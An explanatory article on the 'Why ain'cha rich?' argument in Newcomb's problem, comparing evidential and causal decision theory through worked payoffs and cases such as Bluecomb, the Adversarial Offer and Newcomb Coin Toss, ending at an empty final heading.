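# The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument in Newcomb's problem

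## What is the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument?

The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument (WAR) comes from decision theory, the part of philosophy that studies what makes a choice rational. It starts from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which people who choose one way end up, on average, with far more money than people who choose the other way. Defenders of the argument infer that the richer people chose rationally and the poorer ones did not. If they are right, causal decision theory, one of the two leading accounts of rational choice, is mistaken, because anyone who follows it ends up in the poorer group. Philosophers also use "WAR argument" for any argument that infers the rationality of a choice or a theory from the greater average winnings of the people who follow it.

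### Newcomb's problem

Two boxes stand in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a very reliable predictor, perhaps using a scan of your brain, predicted which you would do. If it predicted that you would one-box, it put the million in the opaque box. If it predicted that you would two-box, it left the opaque box empty. You know all of this, including that nothing you do now can change what the predictor did yesterday.

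| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay. Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's reliability, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. Later writers often use 90%, as do all the calculations below.

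There is a simple argument for each choice. Nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million and nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000, which is a reason to take one. But each column of the table shows that, whatever the opaque box holds, taking both leaves you $1,000 better off, which is a reason to take both. Nozick tried the puzzle on friends and students and found that almost all of them thought the answer obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was, and each half thought the other silly, according to a passage quoted in a *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the collection *Newcomb's Problem*. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% favoured one box and 31% gave some other answer.

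### Two ways to value a choice

Both leading theories start from credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The conditional probability P(K | A) is the probability of K given that A is true, which is the probability of K and A together divided by the probability of A. You might have a credence of 0.5 that the million is in the box. But your credence that it is there given that you take one box should be 0.9, since the predictor is right nine times in ten.

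Let K range over circumstances, each of which includes everything relevant to the outcome that your present act cannot causally affect. Only two circumstances matter in Newcomb's problem, one where the million is there and one where it isn't. Let u(A, K) be the value to you of doing A in circumstance K. Assume that you care only about money and value every extra dollar equally.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the greatest value of

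V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(A, K)

and causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the greatest value of

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K),

where the sum in each case runs over all the circumstances. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the same collection, gives the difference in plain words: a follower of EDT picks the act that brings the best news about the world, and a follower of CDT picks the act that does most to improve it. In the formulas the whole difference lies in the weights. EDT weights each circumstance by how probable it is given the act. CDT weights it by how probable it is, full stop, so that the same weights apply to every act you are considering.

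Now put in the numbers. For EDT:

V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing has a much higher average payoff, and it would still come out ahead with a far less reliable predictor. If the predictor's reliability is r, the average payoff is r × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for two-boxing, so one-boxing leads whenever r exceeds 50.05%. With a predictor who is right 60% of the time, one-boxing averages $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000.

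For CDT, let p be your credence that the million is there. Then

U(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead, whatever p is. Reliability affects p but not the gap.

Two-boxers can recognize that they will probably not get the million. Someone who is sure of taking both boxes should have a credence of only 0.1 that the million is there, and putting p = 0.1 into the second formula gives $101,000, the same figure that EDT gives for two-boxing. So the two camps can agree on how much a committed two-boxer should expect to get, but they disagree about whether that figure counts against two-boxing.

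A few philosophers doubt that the two theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. Gallow reports that José Luis Bermúdez thinks that in realistic cases you can find out all the readily available information about the prediction before you act. Your act then gives you no further evidence about what is in the box, so P(K | A) equals P(K), and a follower of EDT takes both boxes too. Most people who discuss the WAR argument set such cases aside and assume that your choice remains good evidence of what the predictor did, an assumption without which followers of EDT would not end up richer.

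### Where the taunt comes from

The exchange goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who circulated *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* as a discussion paper in 1976 and published it in 1978. They favoured two-boxing, so they had to account for how well one-boxers do. They concluded that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

The argument's name came a little later from David Lewis, another two-boxer. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), he described how one-boxers taunt their opponents by asking, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis sided with Gibbard and Harper, replying that two-boxers never had a million to turn down, but he conceded that one-boxers could keep disagreeing without contradicting themselves.

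Lewis explained the disagreement by pointing to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers go by indicative conditionals: if I take one box, I will be a millionaire, and if I take both, I won't. Two-boxers go by counterfactual conditionals, which concern how things would be if one acted differently: if I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than I will be after taking both. These are compatible. Suppose the opaque box is empty and you are about to take both. Before you look, you can reasonably think that if you take only the opaque box, you will probably find a million in it, because taking one box would be strong evidence that the million is there. It is also true that if you took only the opaque box, you would leave with nothing.

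The two-boxer's claim depends on a reading of the counterfactual in which the past stays as it was while we imagine a different act. People sometimes reason backwards instead, from a supposed change to what must have happened earlier. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a paper that defends one-boxing, gives the example of someone obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep. We might say that if they had got up at six rather than eight, they would have gone to bed at ten rather than midnight. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, we can say that if you took one box, the predictor would have seen it coming and you would be rich. Lewis calls such counterfactuals "back-tracking" and is not persuaded by them, and Gibbard and Harper also need a reading that excludes them. One can doubt that counterfactuals in ordinary English always hold the past fixed, but *Two-boxing is irrational* grants that Gibbard and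 Harper are free to stipulate the meaning they want. That seems right, so even once the meanings of both conditionals are agreed, the dispute remains over which should guide a choice. Gibbard and Harper held that a rational person facing a major decision asks, of each possible act, what would happen if they did it.

### The imagined long run

One round proves little because the predictor errs one time in ten, so a two-boxer may leave with $1,001,000 and a one-boxer with nothing. Writers on the argument therefore imagine many rounds. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) describes two players who face the problem once a month for a very long time. Eva always takes one box, and Casey always takes both. Over 100 rounds with a 90% reliable predictor, Eva can expect about $90 million and Casey about $10.1 million. About $10 million of Casey's money would come from the roughly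 ten rounds that the predictor got wrong.

Wells also stipulates that in each round the player believes she is making a one-off decision, and that between rounds she forgets her earlier decisions and their outcomes. The comparison depends on these stipulations. If Casey knew that more rounds were coming and thought that the predictor studied her record, she could take one box this month to get a million next month. A causal theorist would have no objection, because her choice would help to cause the later prize. That would be a different problem, since WAR uses the long run only to illustrate the odds in a single choice.

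### Three versions of the argument

Lewis's taunt is a question, and people have turned it into an argument in different ways. The simplest uses expected return, meaning the average amount that a choice would bring in over such a long run. Wells sets it out roughly like this:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a higher expected return than two-boxing.
2. A choice is rational if and only if no alternative has a higher expected return.
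3. So in Newcomb's problem only one-boxing is rational.

The sums above establish the first premise, but Wells objects to the second. The expected return of an act, as calculated here, is V(A), the quantity that followers of EDT maximise. So saying that rational people maximise expected return amounts to saying that EDT is true, which causal theorists deny.

In Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer named Erica tries to give a two-boxer named Chloe an independent reason to accept the second premise. Erica argues that whatever it is rational to choose once, it is rational to choose every time one faces the same choice. By the weak law of large numbers, the more rounds one plays, the closer to certain it becomes that one's average winnings will lie within any given distance of the expected return. Erica can therefore replace a single gamble with a nearly certain average of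 about $900,000 a round for herself and about $101,000 for Chloe. This explains why the long run is worth thinking about, but it does little to move a two-boxer, who already accepted those averages and was asking why they should settle the matter.

Another version puts the weight on what people can know beforehand. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, argue along these lines, which Weatherson (2024) restates in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*:

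1. On average, one-boxing brings in more than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So a follower of CDT who faces Newcomb's problem must take the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to do what is irrational according to CDT. The appeal to foresight rules out bad luck as an excuse. Nobody thinks less of sensible people's judgement when they lose money through bad luck, but a two-boxer could have forecast her result before she chose. Lewis, writing on behalf of two-boxers, agreed that they did not have this excuse: "We knew what to expect."

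Weatherson doubts the step from the fourth line to the conclusion, and he thinks that defenders of EDT in particular are in no position to take it. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, questions the word "foreseeably". Ahmed counts an outcome as foreseeable if one can foresee it on the evidence the agent has when choosing. Schwarz replies that ranking choices by their foreseeable results in this sense means calculating expected payoffs with probabilities conditional on each act, which makes EDT a premise again. If that is correct, this version has the same flaw as the one from expected return, but the flaw is harder to spot. Schwarz does allow that a cruder, statistical form of the argument, which considers only who gets rich and not what anyone could foresee, seems to avoid it.

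Wells gives that thought its most careful form by treating it as an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning in which we accept a hypothesis because it accounts for some fact better than its rivals do. If one poker player beats another at the same table over a thousand nights, the obvious explanation is that she plays better. In the same spirit:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer, on average, than people who follow CDT.
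2. The best explanation of this is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. So in Newcomb's problem EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.

Wells notes that the first premise doesn't need to be tested by experiment, because the description of the problem already supports it. Causal theorists accept it too. Neither premise defines rationality as maximising V, so the argument doesn't assume EDT from the start. That makes it the best of the three versions. It is also the easiest to attack openly, because it now depends on whether the players' judgement explains the gap in their winnings. Wells thinks it doesn't, and that Casey is poorer than Eva because the boxes in front of Casey were usually empty before she chose.

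## Is it fair to compare the winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers?

Wells's explanation of why Casey is poorer than Eva follows those of Gibbard and Harper and of Lewis. James Joyce also defended it in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), and Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls it the opportunity defence. According to the defence, two-boxers are poorer because the predictor offered them less, not because they chose badly. Schwarz explains it by comparing the options each player had. A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 chose it over $1,001,000, whereas a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 chose it over nothing.

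Joyce imagines a conversation between Rachel, who took the extra $1,000, and Irene, who left it behind and is rich. When Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich too, Rachel answers that she is not the sort of person the predictor expects to leave $1,000 behind, so $1,000 was the most she could have got whatever she did. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like Irene. A causal theorist can say yes, and Rachel does, since being that sort of person would have made her rich. Irene takes this as an admission that Rachel chose wrongly, but Rachel envies the boxes Irene had in front of her and still thinks that anyone with those boxes should take both.

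### Blue eyes

Wells offers Bluecomb as a case where nobody would dispute the defence. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but yesterday a very reliable observer looked at you and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if you seemed to have blue eyes. Every month, Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box and nearly always gets $1,000,000, while Green, who doesn't, takes both boxes and nearly always gets $1,000.

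Blue is far richer, but Blue gives up $1,000 a month for nothing. Now suppose that a foolish theory recommends one-boxing in Bluecomb, and that its followers tend to have blue eyes. They will be richer on average than people who follow sensible advice. If we could judge a theory's advice by its followers' wealth, we would have to conclude that the foolish theory is right. Wells thinks the WAR argument makes the same mistake. Lewis uses the word "pre-reward" for paying people before they choose, based on a prediction. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans your brain for a property E, which most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. Then the predictor pre-rewards people for having E, much as the observer in Bluecomb pre-rewards people for having blue eyes.

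But Bluecomb differs from Newcomb's problem in what the agent knows. Blue knows the colour of her own eyes, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the opaque box, and EDT tells her to take both boxes, as Wells points out. In Newcomb's problem you don't know whether you have E, and your choice is strong evidence about it. A one-boxer can say that this is why average winnings matter in Newcomb's problem but not in Bluecomb. So Bluecomb refutes the general principle that the richer group must have chosen better, but a one-boxer doesn't need a principle that general.

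Wells does think winnings sometimes reveal good judgement. In another example, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. Watson takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Dudley insists on paying $3,000 for it and loses $2,000 on average. Both face the same odds, so only Dudley's bad choice can explain the difference.

### Did the two-boxer have a chance at the million?

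In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed agrees that, whatever the opaque box holds, you would have got more by taking both boxes. But he writes, in a passage that Schwarz quotes, that this "looks beside the point". In Ahmed's view, causal theorists merely have an intuition that what would have happened had you chosen otherwise is relevant to rational choice, and they stick to it despite overwhelming evidence that people who ignore such things do better. Schwarz replies that evidential theorists also rely on an intuition, that what matters is how things will be if you do choose a certain way, and they stick to it at the cost of a guaranteed $1,000. People who ignore what would have happened do better only because the predictor gives them better boxes.

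In his 2019 paper, Ahmed instead allows that opportunities matter and argues that, on a popular view of when people lack them, the two-boxer had one. His argument uses Frankfurt cases, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In these cases, Black watches Jones for signs that Jones will choose something Black doesn't want, and is ready to step in and change the choice. Black never has to, because Jones does what Black wants anyway. On the usual reading, Jones is responsible for what he did although he had no opportunity to do anything else.

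In the version Ahmed starts from, Jones votes for Obama by pressing a button. If a chip in his brain had detected a pattern that always comes before a decision to vote for McCain, it would have alerted Black, who would have made Jones choose Obama. In the first of Ahmed's two changes to the story, Black can interfere only with the voting machine. If the pattern appears, he rigs the machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones can now press the McCain button, but he still has no opportunity to vote for McCain.

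In the second step, the machine pays out money instead of recording votes. The Obama button pays $1,000 and the McCain button pays nothing, but if the pattern appears, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones then presses. Jones knows all this. The pattern never appears, and he presses the Obama button and gets $1,000.

This is a Newcomb problem. The pattern comes about seven seconds before the choice, so Jones can't affect it by choosing, and the Obama button pays $1,000 more either way. But everyone who presses the McCain button gets the million. Ahmed argues as follows:

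1. Jones had an opportunity to press the McCain button, because nobody would have stopped him.
2. Jones had no opportunity to press it without getting the million, because Black had arranged things to rule that out.
3. So Jones had an opportunity to get the million.

If that is right, Jones can't excuse his $1,000 by saying that he never had a chance of more.

A causal theorist can reject the second line by defining opportunities with counterfactuals. On this definition, you have an opportunity to get something if, given the actual past, you would have got it had you taken some option open to you. The pattern had not appeared, so Jones would have got nothing if he had pressed the McCain button. But the definition also implies that Jones had an opportunity to vote for McCain in the original story, since Black was not in fact about to interfere. Ahmed accepts all of this and claims only that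 nobody can keep both the opportunity defence and the usual reading of Frankfurt cases.

This doesn't seem hard for most causal theorists to accept, since they already use counterfactuals of this kind to decide what to do. Ahmed also doubts, more tentatively, that lacking an opportunity in the counterfactual sense is always a good excuse. He borrows a case from William MacAskill in which the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame someone who takes both boxes, even if they protest that they couldn't have saved the children by the time they chose. Many people will find this plausible, but a convinced two-boxer can answer that it is the original one-boxing intuition with higher stakes.

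### What would a fair comparison be?

Perhaps the two sides could agree on a rule for when winnings are comparable. A plausible rule is that people's winnings reflect the rationality of their decisions only if their situations are alike in everything except the decisions themselves and whatever those decisions make a difference to. This rule correctly implies that comparing Blue's and Green's winnings in Bluecomb is unfair, because they differ in eye colour and their decisions make no difference to that.

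Whether the comparison is fair depends on what "make a difference" means. If it means "cause", then one-boxers and two-boxers differ in something their decisions make no difference to, because nothing you do today causes the million to be in the box or not. The comparison is then unfair and the WAR argument fails. But if a decision makes a difference to whatever it is evidence about, your decision makes a difference to the contents of the opaque box. In that case the rule doesn't exclude the comparison, and the WAR argument can proceed.

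Someone who reads the phrase causally has already accepted the causal theorist's view of what should matter to a chooser, and an evidential reading likewise assumes the rival view, so either reading decides the result in advance. Causal theorists would have the same problem if they argued that CDT is true because rational choice is about making a difference and making a difference is causing something.

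Schwarz finds the same disagreement in the phrase "the same choice". He imagines giving a dinner at which people with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while people with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but this isn't evidence for either theory, because the two groups did not face the same choice. Ahmed counts people as facing the same choice when they have the same relevant information, as Eva and Casey do, and by this standard one-boxers win more. For Schwarz, everything relevant outside their control must be the same, including what is in the opaque box, and two-boxers then always win $1,000 more. Ahmed objects that nobody can justify Schwarz's standard without begging the question, and Schwarz agrees but says the same is true of Ahmed's.

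Giving the players equal opportunities is also harder than it looks. In Gallow's dialogue, the one-boxer, Erica, objects that any attempt compares someone predictable with someone unpredictable. Suppose we let Eva play Casey's rounds, in which the opaque box is empty nine times out of ten. Eva takes one box every time, so the predictor is now wrong about her nine times out of ten. This makes the boxes equal by taking away the predictor's skill, which was the point of the problem. Chloe, the two-boxer, eventually gives up looking for a single long run in which to compare everyone.

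So the opportunity defence won't persuade a one-boxer, but it doesn't have to. The WAR argument was supposed to give causal theorists a reason to change their minds, and it can't do that if it relies on a standard of comparison they reject.

### From the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem

Another way to test the defence is to take a case where almost everyone accepts it and gradually change that case into Newcomb's problem. Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) starts with the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Susan would enjoy smoking, and nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke. A healthy non-smoker might ask a dying smoker, "If you're so smart, why are you dying?" The smoker can answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own, and Neal finds this answer convincing.

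Defenders of EDT often agree that Susan should smoke, because she can already infer from her craving that she probably has the lesion, and giving in to it provides no further evidence. That would make the case like Bluecomb. Neal therefore supposes that everyone wants to smoke equally, and that the lesion works by inclining people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Susan's choice is then new evidence about whether she has the lesion. Neal thinks that the smoker's answer is as good as before, but that it is less clear that a non-smoker "could have done better", since people without the lesion tend not to reason in the way that leads to smoking.

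In an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single prediction for a whole population. If most people would take one box, everyone finds the million, and if most would take both, nobody does. Suppose you know that 90% of people would choose the same way, but not which way, and you consider yourself typical. Your own choice is then good evidence about what the majority would choose, so EDT seems to recommend taking one box. But Neal points out that the WAR argument fails here, because if anyone finds a million then everyone does, so the two-boxers in any population are $1,000 richer than the one-boxers.

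A one-boxer could try to revive the argument by pooling the results from many towns, half with a one-boxing majority and half with a two-boxing majority. Nine in ten one-boxers would then live in towns where everyone finds the million, and one-boxers would be much richer on average. But they would obviously owe this to their neighbours, so the opportunity defence looks very strong here.

In the standard problem the predictor makes a separate prediction for each person, perhaps by checking how people with similar backgrounds have chosen. Neal recommends taking both boxes here too, arguing that the choice and the prediction have common causes, as with smoking and cancer. He relies on this analogy rather than a new answer to "Why ain'cha rich?" He makes an exception for nearly perfect predictors, which he thinks would have to simulate your thoughts in detail. You couldn't then tell whether you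 were the real player or the simulation whose choice determines what goes in the box, and Neal calculates that both CDT and EDT would recommend taking one box.

### The Adversarial Offer

The opportunity defence works best when the poorer player took all the money available to them. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case in which a follower of CDT loses money on average despite being free to walk away. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

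Whichever box you buy, there is only a 25% chance that it contains the $3, so on average you get

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

and you would do better to buy nothing. A follower of CDT calculates differently. Let p₁ and p₂ be your credences, before you decide, that the seller predicted you would buy the first or the second box, and let p₀ be your credence that she predicted you would buy neither. These add up to 1. The first box contains money unless she predicted that you would buy it, so your credence that it contains money is p₀ + p₂. For the second box it is p₀ + p₁. Together these come to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. For that box CDT gives an expected gain of at least

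0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

and therefore recommends buying it.

A disappointed buyer can't complain of a lack of better options, because walking away would have cost nothing. If the box turns out to be empty, the seller must have predicted that purchase, so the other box contained $3. The seller doesn't need to be very good at predicting. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, and CDT will still recommend a purchase that loses about five cents on average.

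Because the two camps disagree about which averages matter, Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the buyer is certain to lose money. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A follower of CDT expects that he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He is then certain to lose $0.20, though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

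Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends causal theorists but not the purchase. He thinks that Oesterheld and Conitzer are wrong to use the buyer's credences from before deliberation. On the version of CDT he prefers, an option must still look best at the moment you choose it. As you lean towards the first box, you become more confident that it is empty, and the second looks better. The reverse happens if you lean towards the second, and if you lean towards buying neither, you should expect to find $3 in both. So you should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how your indecision will end, you make a profit on average and do better than a follower of EDT, who buys nothing.

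But if the seller can foresee it, no choice is stable, and neither is any state of indecision. Schwarz still finds buying nothing intuitively better than buying a box, though he could understand the view that the norms of rationality don't settle what to do here. Oesterheld and Conitzer have a similar worry about relying on randomness, since the seller might leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise. Schwarz's answer may keep a form of CDT from recommending the purchase, but it does so by changing the theory's advice, not by appealing to the opportunity defence.

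### Wealth created and wealth held

Causal theorists could say that winnings have nothing to do with rationality, but Gallow's Chloe finds that too drastic. She proposes that we should judge people by the wealth their choices create and not by the wealth they end up with. We don't call an heir a wise investor just because he is rich, since we also want to know how large his fortune would have been had he invested differently. Similarly, Chloe measures what a choice earns by comparing it with the alternative in the same circumstance. With two options, A and B, the wealth created by choosing A is

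Σ P(K | A) · [u(A, K) − u(B, K)]

The probabilities are conditional on the act, as in EDT, so Chloe considers the circumstances that someone who chooses A should expect to face. The difference in brackets is causal, because it compares two acts while holding the circumstance fixed. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing in every circumstance. Erica protests that she gave up the thousand to get the million, but Chloe answers that the million would have been there either way.

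Chloe's standard gives a less comfortable result in a game where you must take exactly one of two envelopes, X and Y. Y always contains $20. X contains $100 if a 90% reliable predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing if it expected you to take X.

| Your choice | Your average return | What the other envelope would have averaged | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

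Both choices waste money by this measure, but taking X wastes less, so Chloe says you are required to take X. Erica finds this silly, since people who take Y get $20 every time and people who take X average $10. Chloe replies that people who take Y usually have $100 within reach and leave it there, and that being irrational can make people rich.

That reply is consistent, but it is harder to accept than the opportunity defence. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can say they took all the money available, but someone who takes X can't, because Y contained $20 every time.

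## Do evidential deciders ever end up predictably poorer?

Causal theorists could also turn the argument against EDT. If followers of EDT end up predictably poorer in some other problem, one-boxers must either give up EDT or admit that being poorer doesn't show that you chose badly. Lewis tried the most direct way of constructing such a problem and found that it can't work.

### Lewis's impossible problem

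Lewis imagines that the predictor changes his policy. Until now, he has left a million for people he expected to make the choice that is irrational according to CDT. From now on, he will leave it for people he expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT, whichever that is. If neither choice is irrational according to EDT, he will never leave it. He announces the new policy, and everyone knows that he is as reliable as ever.

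Which choice does EDT call irrational in the new problem? Let *a* be the probability that the million is there given that you take one box, and *b* the probability that it is there given that you take both. The sure $1,000 is worth 0.001 of a million, so EDT compares *a* with *b* + 0.001. There are three possibilities:

| Suppose that | EDT then forbids | The predictor's policy then makes *a* about | and *b* about |
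|---|---|---|---|
| *a* is less than *b* + 0.001 | one-boxing | 1 | 0 |
| *a* equals *b* + 0.001 | neither | 0 | 0 |
| *a* is greater than *b* + 0.001 | two-boxing | 0 | 1 |

Every row leads to a contradiction. In the top row, for example, *a* has to be less than *b* + 0.001, but the policy makes *a* about 1 and *b* about 0. This happens because a convincing promise to reward an act makes the act good news, and EDT recommends the act that is the best news. So nobody can convincingly promise a large reward for an act that EDT forbids.

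Lewis considers the objection that someone might reason, "I'm going to do what EDT recommends, so there is almost certainly no million for me, so I should take both boxes and get my thousand." If this person gives one-boxing a probability of zero, then *a* is undefined and the contradiction in the top row disappears. Lewis answers that people who are still deliberating can't already be certain what they will do. They must be unsure of something about themselves, most plausibly which standard of rationality they will follow, so they can't start out certain that they will follow EDT.

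Lewis wanted to show that everyone must accept Gibbard and Harper's moral, that a good predictor can make irrational people rich. If the new problem were possible, one-boxers would have to accept the moral by their own standard. Because it is impossible, one-boxers can consistently reject the moral and two-boxers can consistently accept it. "So it's a standoff," Lewis wrote. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, agrees that the WAR argument doesn't resolve the dispute, and Neal notes that 57 years of debate about Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus.

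But Lewis's proof covers only a single choice that a predictor openly offers to reward. Later writers looked for cases in which the chooser receives information before choosing, or must make several choices in a row.

### Betting against the Yankees

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, describes Mary, a follower of EDT who bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She knows that the Yankees win 90% of the time. Before each game she must take one of two bets:

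| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Just before Mary bets, a perfect predictor of her bets and the games tells her whether she will win her bet. If he says she will win, a bet on the Yankees will bring her $1 and a bet on the Red Sox $2. If he says she will lose, the Yankees bet will cost her $2 and the Red Sox bet $1. EDT recommends the Red Sox either way, so Mary bets on them every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game.

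A follower of CDT asks how likely each team is to win, since his bet can't affect that. On its own, the announcement that he will win or lose his bet gives him no evidence about the game, so he still gives the Yankees a 90% chance. He backs them every time and gains an average of 70 cents per bet.

Ahmed and Price argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe in backwards causation. That discussion seems relevant because, once Mary hears that she will win, she is supposed to think that backing the Red Sox guarantees a Red Sox victory. Ahmed and Price also argue that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of acts.

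Wells explains that the averages are misleading. Mary is poorer overall only because she hears nine times out of ten that she will lose. Before the announcement, she expects bets on the Red Sox to lose money, but EDT doesn't yet recommend them. It recommends them only after the announcement, when she rightly expects them to do better than bets on the Yankees. Among people who hear that they will win, Red Sox backers get $2 and Yankees backers get $1. Red Sox backers also come out $1 ahead among people who hear that they will lose.

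This is a good reply for anyone who thinks, as Ahmed does, that we should compare people who have the same information. It is also much like the opportunity defence, with the announcement in place of the contents of the opaque box. One-boxers who use it can't object to excuses of that kind in general, only to excuses based on facts that the chooser didn't know. Someone whose only argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers get rich can't use this reply. As Schwarz points out, the same sort of statistics would show that EDT doesn't work, because its followers consistently do worse over a long series of games.

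The causal side also has a problem, because Arntzenius assumes, in a footnote, that the follower of CDT has no opinion about which bet he will take. If he instead expects to back the Yankees and then hears that he will lose, he should conclude that the Red Sox will probably win, and CDT will recommend backing them. CDT recommends the Yankees only if his credence that they will win is above 2/3. Once he knows that he will lose, the Yankees win only if he backs the Red Sox, so CDT recommends the Yankees only if his credence that he will back them is below 1/3. He can't have that credence and also expect to follow CDT's recommendation.

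Wells considers whether adding a fee would make the example work against EDT. Before the series begins, you may pay a small amount to keep the predictor silent throughout. Eva, who follows EDT, pays because she would otherwise keep betting on the Red Sox. But Casey, who knows she follows CDT, can't be sure she would always bet on the Yankees if the predictor spoke, so she pays too and ends up no better off than Eva.

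### Paying not to know

Arntzenius does identify a more general weakness, which is that a follower of EDT can sometimes foresee that new information will change her preference, whatever it turns out to be. In Newcomb's problem Eva prefers to take one box. If she could look inside the opaque box first, she would prefer to take both, whether she saw a million or nothing. CDT weights outcomes by your credences in the circumstances. Your present credence in a circumstance should equal the average of the credences you expect to have after learning more, so you can't expect new information to push it in one direction. EDT instead uses probabilities conditional on an act, which don't have to average out in this way.

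This can make followers of EDT pay to avoid free information. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which you may look into the opaque box for free but must pay to choose without looking. With a 90% reliable predictor, Eva expects $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $799,000 to keep the box closed. This is odd, but it doesn't yet support a WAR argument against EDT, because if the fee is small, Eva still ends up far richer than Casey, who looks and takes both boxes.

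In the problem Wells calls Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin decides what is in the box, so the predictor can't favour anyone. As in Watson and Dudley's case, the box contains either a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and you may take it for free or insist on paying $3,000 for it. After the coin has settled the contents, a predictor predicts whether you will pay for the box, and then sets a light:

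| | Predictor expects you to take it for free | Predictor expects you to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| The box contains the cheque | Light on | Another coin toss decides |
| The box contains the bill | Another coin toss decides | Light off |

You may look at the light before deciding about the box, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is perfect, and that Eva looks and sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor must have expected it. The light is never on when he expected payment and the box contains the bill, so the box contains the cheque and she gains $3,000. If she takes the box for free, he must have expected that instead. The light is then always on with the cheque and on half the time with the bill, so the chance of the cheque is 2/3 and her average gain is

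2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 ≈ $2,667.

EDT therefore recommends paying for the box.

Now suppose the light is off. Taking the box for free would mean that it contains the bill, a certain loss of $4,000. Paying for it would mean a 1/3 chance of the cheque, and an average of

1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 ≈ −$3,667.

EDT recommends paying again. Wells shows that the advice is the same with a predictor who is 99% reliable.

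So Eva knows that if she looks, she will pay for the box whatever she sees. Before she looks, this seems foolish even to her, because without the light her choice is no evidence about a fair coin toss. Paying for the box then averages −$2,000, while taking it for free averages +$1,000. If she pays the fee to avoid looking, she will take the box for free and average −$1,000 after the fee. That is better than −$2,000, so EDT recommends paying the fee.

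Casey sees that paying for the box costs her $3,000 whether it contains the cheque or the bill. She keeps her $2,000, looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and averages +$1,000. Eva can't appeal to the opportunity defence, because the coin gave them both the same chance of a cheque. Wells concludes that EDT gives irrational advice here. His conclusion is compatible with Lewis's proof, since no one in Newcomb Coin Toss offers a large reward for a particular choice.

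### Would binding help?

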